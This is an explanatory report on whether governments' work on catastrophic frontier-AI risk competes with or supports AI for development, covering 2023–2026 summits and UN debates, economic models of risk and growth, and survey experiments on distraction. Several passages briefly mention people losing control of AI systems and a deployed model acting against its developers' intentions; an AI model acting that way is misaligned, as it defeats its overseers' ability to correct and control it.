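# Catastrophic AI risk and AI for development: whether the two priorities compete or support each other

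## The two agendas and the three arguments

Governments that work together on artificial intelligence (AI) have two aims. One is to prevent disasters from the most capable AI systems. The other is to give poorer countries the means to use AI and to deal with the damage AI already does. Since 2023, governments have disagreed about which aim should come first and whether progress on one helps or hinders the other.

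The disagreement was plain at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026, during the week of leaders' speeches. On 21 September, Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, called for stronger control of the most advanced models in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The 22 signatories were leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. Støre had given his reason a few days earlier in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), saying that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had announced that they were losing control of their products.

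Other governments came to New York to ask for affordable access to AI, training, technology and a part in writing the rules. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had little part in making, according to the Reuters report in Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, spoke at the same session and urged governments to cooperate. Khalilur Rahman, the foreign minister of Bangladesh, who chaired the UN debate, counted 128 delegations that had raised AI, up from five delegations four years earlier. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, counted 135 leaders, up from three in 2017, in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace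 capacity to respond* (2026). The counts differ, but both show that most of the UN's 193 members raised AI, when only a handful had done so before.

### What each agenda asks for

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, gives the diplomatic definition, which governments agreed at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. It covers models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, and some narrower systems that could cause similar harm. A model that met this definition in 2023 is ordinary now, and rules for frontier AI apply to a small and changing set of products from a few companies.

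Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large, possibly irreversible harm from AI. Someone might use a model to help make a biological weapon, a system might fail where failure is disastrous, or people might lose control of a system that does not do what they intended. The Bletchley governments were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Present harms are those AI already causes: discrimination, fraud, surveillance, job loss, and failures in languages in which nobody tested the system. The Elders, a group of former presidents, prime ministers and other public figures, want the term "AI safety" to cover social, political and economic effects as well, and note that the most vulnerable people often bear the worst of them. The line between the two is not sharp. The Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025), a campaign for international limits on AI, lists systematic human rights abuses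 alongside engineered pandemics and the loss of human control.

The frontier-risk agenda puts catastrophic risk from frontier AI first. The September appeal is typical of its requests. The signatories called for mandatory testing of models before release, and for companies to give qualified outside evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also asked UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, make verification possible, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. They added that these measures should not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits.

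Some supporters want more than testing. The Red Lines campaign asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no developer may cross. Others favour pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development so that safeguards can keep up. Støre came close to this when he said that the most advanced models should develop only as fast as people can stay in control of them (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). The usual advocates of the frontier-risk agenda are AI scientists, campaigners, some heads of AI companies, and governments, mostly of rich countries.

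The development agenda puts access to AI and its use for economic and social development first. Its supporters point to large possible gains. The World Bank has said that AI could let developing countries achieve a century's worth of development in a decade if they close their gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. The International Monetary Fund has estimated a gain of about 4% for sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years. Dunya News reported both figures. Both gains depend on conditions that many countries do not meet. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, said in China Daily's *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits* (2024) that most people, especially those in developing countries, did not yet have real access to the technology.

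The agenda's main request is therefore capacity building, which means giving countries the computing power, data, skills and institutions to build, use, test and regulate AI. The fullest official list of measures is in the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), where member states encouraged one another to provide finance, training, technical assistance, joint research laboratories and transfers of technology "on mutually agreed terms". Because the terms must be mutually agreed, the owner of a technology is free to refuse.

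Capacity building also includes the means to cope when AI goes wrong. Gill, citing a World Bank report, told journalists that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six. A government that asks for such a team is pursuing both safety and development.

The main advocates of this agenda are the governments of the Global South, meaning the low- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific, along with China and much of the UN system. Many of them also demand a vote on the rules. This is separate from access, since a country could get cheap AI services and still have no influence over the terms. Concern about present harms is also distinct from the development agenda, since a government can want AI in every ministry and care very little about surveillance.

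### How the agendas came to share documents

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the G20 and UNESCO all issued international principles for AI between 2019 and 2021, before this dispute began. The release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022 led governments to move faster. In October 2023 alone, the G7 leaders welcomed a code of conduct for developers, President Biden signed an order on AI safety and President Xi Jinping introduced a Chinese plan for global AI governance. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a note published for the American Society of International Law, gives this history.

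After that, safety and development repeatedly appeared in the same texts, probably because each side needed the other's support. Advanced models cross borders easily, so a safety declaration from a handful of Western states would have achieved little. The Bletchley summit included China, India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, and its declaration had a clause on capacity building. Developing countries hold the majority in the General Assembly, so a sponsor who wants consensus there has to offer them something. Both sides could express their aims in terms of the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. In the resolution of March 2024, member states reasoned that trustworthy AI would speed progress towards the goals and that badly made or malicious AI could hold it back.

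Rivalry between the United States and China also helped. The United States led the March resolution and gathered more than 120 co-sponsors. In July, China followed with its own resolution on capacity building, which the United States supported. It had more than 140 co-sponsors (China Daily, *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation*, 2024).

The main events run as follows.

- November 2023: at Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the European Union endorse the first summit declaration on AI safety.
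- March 2024: the UN General Assembly adopts resolution 78/265, on safe AI for sustainable development, without a vote.
- May 2024: in Seoul, ten countries and the European Union endorse a leaders' declaration on safety, innovation and inclusion.
- July 2024: the General Assembly adopts resolution 78/311, on capacity building.
- February 2025: in Paris, 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union sign a joint statement.
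- February 2026: India hosts the fourth summit of the series in New Delhi.
- July 2026: the UN holds its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance.
- September 2026: Norway and Finland release their call for control of frontier AI models.
- November 2026: Barbados and the UN host a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown.

The membership changed a good deal from one meeting to the next. Every country in the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) was rich, although its leaders promised to involve a wide range of others. Many more governments joined in Paris, but the United States and the United Kingdom, the host of Bletchley, refused to sign, as Business Standard reported. The Global Dialogue came almost three years after Bletchley, and 111 of the countries there, more than half of the UN's members, had never before taken part in any discussion of AI,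 according to António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He presumably meant dedicated talks, since the whole Assembly had adopted the two resolutions of 2024.

None of the listed texts is legally binding. A declaration is a joint political text that states endorse, but no court or inspector enforces it. The March 2024 resolution created no rules and started no treaty negotiations, as *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* points out. By contrast, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, adopted in May 2024, binds the states that join it. The Bridgetown summit was looser than the earlier ones because its organisers planned no negotiated outcome. Participants issued what Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) calls the Bridgetown Call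 to Action on AI Safety for Humanity.

Declarations still have some force. They settle vocabulary that diplomats reuse. The leaders in Seoul, for example, explicitly built on Bletchley and welcomed the March resolution. Declarations also put governments on record, so critics at home and abroad can compare their promises with their budgets. Because signing is so easy, a refusal to sign can be more informative than a signature.

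### Three arguments about how the agendas relate

According to the diversion argument, the frontier-risk agenda takes money, expert staff and ministers' attention away from more urgent work. These resources are limited, and a few rich countries and companies have the most say over where they go. When they go to preventing disasters that may never happen, people whom AI already harms get less protection, and countries without reliable power or computing wait longer for AI's benefits.

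The precondition argument, by contrast, is that without safety there will be few benefits to share. A poor country cannot rely on AI in its hospitals, banks or power grid if nobody has checked that the systems work there. Poor countries are also the least able to recover from an attack or accident that starts in someone else's laboratory. On this view, development requires testing, incident reporting and control over frontier AI.

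According to the avoidance argument, a powerful state can use its support for development to escape testing, verification and pacing. Every government favours development, and a promise to spread the benefits of AI is easy to make and hard to enforce. The state can therefore sign texts about access and inclusion while describing limits on its own companies as an attack on economic growth for the poor. The developing countries that support it get neither protection nor an enforceable share of the gains.

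A speaker may hold more than one of these views. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the Bridgetown summit that safety and inclusion are inseparable, because a country that cannot understand or regulate AI systems cannot protect its people. This is the precondition argument, and *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, quotes her making it. Two months earlier in New York, she had made a different point, that every state should have the chance to shape the rules for a technology that will affect it.

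### Where governments stood in September 2026

William Ruto of Kenya, Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa and the president of Kazakhstan signed the Finnish–Norwegian call at its launch, alongside the leaders of Germany, Canada and Australia. The dispute therefore does not simply set rich countries worried about catastrophe against poor countries that want growth. South Africa also kept pursuing the development agenda after signing. Three days later its foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, told the General Assembly that Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules, and connected this with the continent's critical minerals.

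*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects the widely varying positions of governments outside the Western AI powers and China. Türkiye, whose foreign minister had signed the call, wanted a full UN convention on AI, which goes further than the call. Bangladesh wanted technology transfer, skills and affordable access. The Democratic Republic of Congo supported the UN's Global Dialogue and a proposed fund for capacity building. Like South Africa, it also raised its minerals, in this case cobalt, which suggests that some African governments see minerals as a bargaining tool. South Korea, a rich country with a strong technology industry, made one of the broadest offers on access, a global hub meant to leave no country without AI's basic benefits. Japan preferred to build on the G7's existing principles. India stressed each nation's right to develop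 its own models and strategy.

Resistance to rules came from the South as well. President Javier Milei of Argentina promised not to regulate preemptively and to offer limited liability to companies that operate with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Nigeria, which had been at Bletchley, rejected policy led by fear. Pakistan took the calls for pacing seriously but warned that they could turn into gatekeeping, with a few controlling who may use the technology. Milei's nearest ally on this question among the leaders present was President Donald Trump of the United States, who dismissed concerns about AI risk as a "hoax", according to Dunya News.

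Income therefore predicts a government's position rather poorly. Having frontier companies at home may matter more. By 25 September, 26 countries supported the call, but the United States and China did not, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). Both had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration three years earlier, which asked for cooperation and research but did not mention an international institution with the power to verify.

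## What would make the two agendas zero-sum or complementary

People who disagree about whether work on frontier risk conflicts with development are often answering different questions. Some focus on inputs and say that the two agendas draw on the same money and staff. Others focus on results and say that a safer technology is worth more to the people who use it. A third group focuses on distribution and notes that a rule can protect everyone but leave one country to pay for it. All three can be right at once, so the questions need separate answers.

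### Inputs, results and distribution

The two agendas compete for an input when it could be used for either and there is not enough for both. In a ministry with five AI specialists, for example, one who spends the month assessing frontier models is not helping the health service buy software. Spending a grant on safety takes nothing from development if the donor would never have funded development. Some spending, such as money for computer security teams, serves both agendas.

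The agendas are complementary in their results when more of one raises the value of the other. A diagnostic tool is worth more to a hospital once somebody has tested it on local patients, and the test is worth more when many hospitals use the tool. More of one can also lower the value of the other, as when a safety rule delays a useful model by a year and reduces the return on computers and training that a country has already bought.

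Priorities that compete for the same resources often also make each other more effective. For a hospital on a fixed budget, the choice between another surgeon and better sterilising equipment is zero-sum, because money spent on one can't be spent on the other. But surgeons save more lives with clean instruments, which are of little use without surgeons, so the hospital needs some of each.

It also matters who gains and who loses. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) presents an economic model of AI and financial markets. In the model, the owners of AI collect the surplus while AI displaces other people's labour. Because households cannot fully insure themselves through financial markets, they may veto AI development that would benefit society as a whole. Government transfers from the owners can change this, although some of the money is wasted. The transfers help only modestly when AI's gains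 are moderate, but a great deal when output grows tenfold. Similarly, a government that expects its own country to lose from a worthwhile safety agreement could block it.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and come from no data. A government divides a budget of 10 between safety, s, and development, d. The benefit it delivers is

V = (1 − 0.4 × 0.5^s) × √d, with s + d = 10.

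The square root means each extra unit of development spending adds less than the one before. The bracket is the share of the benefit that survives accidents, misuse and lost trust. With no safety spending, these destroy 40% of the benefit, and each unit of safety spending halves that loss. The last column of the table shows a country that also loses 30% of its access to AI, and 30% of its benefit, whenever safety measures are in force.

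| Safety (s) | Development (d) | Benefit (V) | Benefit with 30% less access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.90 | 1.90 (no measures) |
| 1 | 9 | 2.40 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 8 | 2.55 | 1.78 |
| 3 | 7 | 2.51 | 1.76 |
| 4 | 6 | 2.39 | 1.67 |

Two units of safety spending raise the benefit by about a third, although they take a fifth of the development budget. A third unit lowers the benefit slightly. The government stops at two because further safety spending would reduce the gains from development by more than it reduces losses. The agendas remain complementary even at that point, because safety spending raises the return on development spending. Raising development spending from 8 to 9 adds 0.10 to the benefit with no safety spending and 0.15 with two units of it.

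New money would change the choice. If a donor paid for the two units of safety and left the development budget at 10, the benefit would be 2.85, compared with 2.55 when one budget has to fund both.

The country that loses access does worse with safety measures than without them at every level in the table. At s = 2 its benefit is 1.78, compared with 1.90 without safety measures, and it breaks even only if it loses no more than about 25% of its access. If only one of two such countries loses access, their combined benefit still rises, from 3.79 to 4.33. The country that keeps access gains 0.65 and the other loses 0.12, so the first could compensate the second and keep most of its gain. Without compensation, the country that loses access has a sound reason to object, even though the two countries together are better off.

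The result depends heavily on the assumed loss of 40%. If failures would destroy only 5% of the benefit, the first unit of safety lowers V from 3.00 to 2.93, and the government should spend nothing on safety. The model also leaves out time, uncertainty about whether safety spending works, protection that crosses borders, and rivals who might race ahead. It treats money, staff and computing power as interchangeable. Most importantly, it represents harm only as a percentage loss, so it leaves out catastrophes from which a country cannot recover.

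### How much risk growth can justify

Economists have studied the irreversible case under the name of existential risk, the part of catastrophic risk that would kill everyone or permanently ruin civilisation. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much of it a society should accept in return for faster growth. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, assumes that using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year, and that each year of use carries a chance δ of killing everyone. A planner who cares equally about all people decides how long to use it. Another year is worthwhile as long as

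δ × v(c) ≤ g,

where g is the growth rate and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. With a risk of 1% a year, the expected loss is 6% of a year's consumption and the gain is 10%, and the planner starts to use the AI. As people grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them. The planner stops when v reaches 10.

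How soon that happens depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls, which economists measure with γ (gamma). At γ = 1, doubling a person's consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing however rich the person is, and v rises very slowly. At γ = 2 or more, wellbeing has a ceiling. Today's Americans are already fairly close to it, so more consumption would add little to their wellbeing, while they would still lose all of it if they died. The formula for γ above 1 is v(c) = ū × c^(γ−1) − 1/(γ−1), where ū is that ceiling and c is consumption, set to 1 for the average American today. Jones sets ū so that v(1) is 6.

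In a second model, the AI carries a one-off risk when it is introduced, and Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking. The left half of the table below gives results from the yearly model at a 1% risk, and the right half gives results from the one-off model.

| γ | Years of use | Consumption multiplies by | Total extinction risk | Highest one-off risk, 10% growth | The same, infinite consumption | The same, 10% growth and half the mortality |
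|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 in the one-off model) | 40 | 55 | 33% | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ = 1, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. With γ = 3, even infinite consumption does not justify a risk of 3%. But if AI also halved the death rate, which would double life expectancy to 200 years in the model, a planner with γ = 2 would accept a risk of 29%. Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does, and they directly offset the risk of death.

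The answer also depends heavily on the size of the risk. At 2% a year instead of 1%, the planner does not use the AI for any γ in the table. Jones says that both percentages are invented. The model is therefore more useful for identifying what people must be disagreeing about than for deciding what a government should do.

Jones's most useful point for the dispute between rich and poor countries is that people with low consumption gain more from growth and should accept larger gambles to get it. Under the formula, with γ = 2 and a risk of 2% a year, the average American should refuse the gamble. A person who consumes half as much values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption, and should accept 5.4 years of AI use and a total extinction risk of about 10%. This result assumes the poorer person receives the full 10% growth. If AI raised that person's consumption by only 5% a year, the gain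 would no longer exceed the expected loss, and both people should refuse. A poor country's willingness to accept risk from frontier AI should therefore depend on how much of the growth it can expect. But it cannot opt out of the risk, because extinction would also reach countries that chose not to gamble.

Jones acknowledges that the planner in his model cannot spend money to make AI safer or wait until it is safer. The model also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, and many people would consider extinction far worse. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension* lets the planner pause before using the AI. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, its author found that pausing for some time was best in some of the cases where the original results had been wrong.

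Two years later, Jones took up the missing safety budget in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). The paper starts from the roughly $10 million at which American agencies value a life. At that price, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. In the main case, the risk is 1% over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for the decade, even counting only the people alive today.

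Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend on safety averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33% of the runs, where the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. The same conditions make safety spending a waste in the worked example above. The simulations also use American values of life. By the logic of the earlier paper, a poorer country should spend a smaller share of its income.

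### Why richer societies may buy more safety

In Jones's 2023 model, a world that refuses AI faces no risk of extinction. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) drops that assumption. Dangerous technologies such as nuclear weapons already exist, so a society that stops developing new technology still faces their risks every year. If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, a catastrophe will eventually happen.

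In their main model, a society with technology level A could consume everything that A allows. It consumes a fraction x and gives up the rest for safety, through bans on risky production or spending on protection. The yearly risk of catastrophe is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1,

where δ̄ is a constant. Better technology raises the risk, and sacrifice lowers it. The condition β > α means that a society could make itself safer by holding its consumption steady and putting all its new capacity into protection. A planner who discounts the future picks x at each moment to get the most expected wellbeing.

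While people are poor, the planner sacrifices nothing, because every bit of consumption matters too much. Risk then grows α times as fast as technology. Past a certain level of wealth, extra consumption matters less and the future is worth more, so the planner starts to buy safety. If γ is greater than 1, the yearly risk eventually falls at the rate

g × (β − α)(γ − 1) / (β + γ − 1),

where g is the growth rate of technology. Risk rises and then falls, a shape that economists call a Kuznets curve and have also found in models of pollution. If γ is 1 or less, risk falls too slowly or not at all, and catastrophe is certain in the end. The fast-falling value of consumption that makes Jones's planner cautious is what makes long-term survival possible here.

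Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a world with 2% growth, γ = 1.5, α = 1, β = 2 and a risk today of about 0.1% a year. Risk peaks roughly 25 years from now, and civilisation has about a 65% chance of avoiding catastrophe for good. A sudden ten-year jump in technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points, because the world skips ten dangerous years. They write, "Safety is a luxury." A finance minister in a poor country who puts electricity before frontier risk may be making the choice that is optimal in the model at that income.

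But the model has a single society that grows rich, creates the danger and pays for the protection. In reality, a few rich countries develop frontier AI and many poorer ones share the risk. If willingness to pay for safety rises with income, poorer countries will want less of it than rich ones, and the model gives no reason to expect them to fund it.

The paper's result concerns technology as a whole, with protective and dangerous inventions advancing together, so it isn't a case for speeding up frontier AI either. In one of its examples, protective technology improves at a fixed pace while dangerous technology accelerates, and the chance of survival falls to zero. A government could accept the whole argument, push for growth in power supply, medicine and ordinary software, and still want frontier models to develop more slowly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that growth reduces risk partly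 because it brings severe regulation sooner.

Whether the two agendas compete also depends on how much of the danger is state risk, which comes from having a technology in the world, and how much is transition risk, which comes from developing the next one. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies this distinction to AI. A deployed model can act against its developers' intentions every month it is in use, so slower progress means more months of exposure at each level of capability. The danger in training a stronger model depends on how far the frontier moves, not how fast. For transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conclusion becomes ambiguous. Without a policy response, faster progress may lower total risk, leave it unchanged or raise it, depending on whether hurried experiments are more dangerous than slower ones.

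The revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate with the least total risk is typically above zero and may be high. A society growing more slowly than that can gain both consumption and safety by speeding up, but above that rate it must trade one for the other. A passage from the paper, reproduced in the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), adds that permanent stagnation can lower transition risk, and that faster growth raises it when the danger increases more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. The newsletter's advice to executives, that slowing down does not reduce long-term risk, goes well beyond what the passage supports.

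David Thorstad criticised Aschenbrenner's first version of his model, from 2020, for tying risk to how much people consume, according to a summary of Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*. Thorstad argued that new technology is a more plausible source of the worst dangers, and that without the link to consumption the model gave little reason to expect them to fade. The 2024 version is meant to answer this criticism by making risk depend directly on the level of technology.

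The assumption of good policy is harder to defend, because no existing government comes close to a planner who always spends the right amount on safety. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with no special concern for distant generations, justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do. If rich countries underspend even by that standard, further growth may not make them careful. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, warn that if developers fix an advanced AI system's values before anyone realises that rising consumption increases the danger, society may underestimate the risk and never take the protective measures that wealth could buy.

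### Safety and customers on the same chips

Growth models treat safety as a general sacrifice of consumption. In frontier AI, safety research and other work share a more specific input, the computing power of the leading companies. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes that a company at full speed uses 50% of its computing power to develop stronger models, 45% to serve customers and 5% for safety research. Any extra computing power for safety research has to come from one of the other two uses. If the company takes it from serving customers, new models arrive on time but people get less service until then. If the company takes it from model development, customers keep their present service but wait longer for better models.

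In Gan's scenario, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts. Customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received in that time, about two months' worth, and most of the extra safety research comes early. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. These figures are based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a group that has proposed ways to slow frontier AI, and Gan does not offer them as estimates of the real danger.

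Whether the computing power for safety should come from customer service or model development depends on how much customers would get once the strongest models are finished. If their share would then exceed about 63.5%, they lose less from reduced service now than from a delay in finishing the models; otherwise, slowing development harms them less. One frontier company's accounts for 2026 suggest that at least 73% of its spending on computing goes to uses other than paying customers. Gan finds that for a company like that, cutting model development harms customers less, even if they could later use all the capacity it frees.

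In the growth models, societies shift towards safety as they become richer, whereas the company Gan describes should do relatively more safety work at the start. Knowledge gained early protects against every later AI model, and the dangerous period soon ends. Extra time helps only if safety research is productive, and nobody has measured how productive it is. A country that waits until it is richer to take up frontier safety could start too late to be useful.

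All these models have one planner or one regulated company. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models competing firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence. Above a critical market size, firms race even though winning has a negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but whether it makes disaster more or less likely depends on whether the market is above or below that size. More money for AI therefore does not necessarily make it safer, even when the firms themselves would benefit from more safety.

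Gan also counts all customers together. When a company moves capacity from customers to safety research, the model combines the losses of a bank and a rural clinic into one. In practice, the company would have to decide whose service to cut, and the clinic is probably less profitable than the bank.

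## Whether frontier risk draws attention and money from other needs

People who argue that governments' and donors' work on catastrophic risk takes away from other needs often don't specify what it takes. It could be public concern, space on official agendas, money, or the working time of people who understand AI. Work on catastrophic risk can reduce one of these without reducing the others. For example, an adviser who attends a meeting on catastrophic risk has less time for other needs, even if the public stays just as concerned about them.

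### From the ethics critique to the African critique

The argument became prominent in 2023. That May, AI scientists and heads of AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Researchers who studied discrimination and other harms from existing systems objected. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender wrote in Scientific American that "AI doomers" cited junk science to draw the world's attention to a fantasy about all-powerful machines. They urged policymakers to rely on research into the harms of AI and of handing authority to automated systems. A *Nature* editorial also called "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk "not constructive", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply.

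Few of these critics explained how talking about one danger would reduce action on another. Blake Richards and three other scientists did in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay published in Noema the same year. They argued that institutions, like people, have limited attention, and that people take cues from one another about what deserves it, so a society's attention gathers on a few topics. They also thought that work on present problems, such as the military misuse of AI, would help prevent later catastrophes.

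Other papers discuss who gains from AI. *AI and the falling sky* says that headlines about extinction draw attention away from other subjects, including the fair sharing of AI's risks and benefits, and that technology leaders have a conflict of interest when they steer public debates on ethics. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, from 2024, argues from a Global South perspective that fears voiced by wealthy countries draw capital into the digital economy while people elsewhere bear the burden. It also argues that the usual Western list of immediate harms doesn't describe Southern experience well.

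*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) asks whether talk of existential risk caused each effect that critics attribute to it, and whether that effect would distract anyone. Critics say such talk increases hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the faster development that followed led more people to worry about existential risk. Critics also suspect companies of using distant dangers to hide present ones, but recent company communications show strong concern about immediate harms, which can damage a brand.

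A more specific, current version of the critique is Liz Orembo's *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), a response to the UN's first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva that July. Orembo works at Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy. She separates model risks, which come from what a system can do, from deployment risks, which come from the institutions that use it and the society around it. A model that could help with a biological attack is a model risk. Deployment risks include a credit-scoring system that quietly excludes informal workers and an automated welfare system that offers no way to appeal. She cites a finding by the UN's scientific panel on AI that machine translation had rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticides". A model can cause this kind of harm even if it passes every frontier safety test.

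Orembo adds that common safety instruments depend on working courts, reliable electricity, a capable data protection authority and a press that can expose failures. For example, a company can publish a transparency report and face no consequences if no regulator or journalist can act on it.

Unlike many of the critics of 2023, Orembo calls the fears about frontier models legitimate. She objects that safety institutes test for some harms and leave others under-measured. She wants institutions that produce safety evidence in African conditions, which would add another kind of safety work. She does not ask anyone to stop testing frontier models, but the added work would also need money and experts, so competition for them could return.

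### Public concern

The best direct evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, an online panel, balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and let nobody take part twice.

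In each study, one group read five headlines with short opening texts about existential threats from AI, a second read five about its immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The texts were real news items that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits on up to three measures: capability (how likely they thought AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it), likelihood (the chance that it would happen within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did). Study 1 used only the capability measure. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this measure might mix likelihood with impact, so they separated the two in Study 2 and used all three measures in Study 3.

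The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the ratings. The P-value is the probability of an effect at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no influence. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and the adjusted P-values account for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
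| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people believe more strongly that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Their belief that AI could cause immediate harms did not weaken, and in Study 1 it grew stronger, perhaps because a warning about one danger makes people warier of the technology in general. In Study 3, participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones and rated the two about equal in impact.

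One result supports the diversion argument. In Study 2, the existential headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of ten, with an adjusted P-value just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Study 3 did not replicate this result. Its estimate, with an unadjusted P-value of 0.45, implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is consistent with a small fall but not with one of 0.42. The studies differed in two ways that might matter. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant in that study rated one randomly chosen statement per category, whereas those in Study 3 rated all of them.

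Reading five headlines in one sitting is also very different from living through years of news coverage. The participants came from two rich countries, and they could rate every danger highly, whereas a finance minister has to divide a limited budget. The immediate harms in the study included bias, misinformation and job loss, so the results do not show whether fear of catastrophe makes people less willing to pay for computing power or AI training in poorer countries. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems, which is a weaker claim than the one in the journal article's title.

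A later American test did force people to choose. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed each of 1,063 people 15 sets of four messages about AI, drawn from 18 messages on six themes. Participants picked the message in each set most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition, and the one least likely to. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked only fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also describe a catastrophic risk, did modestly well.

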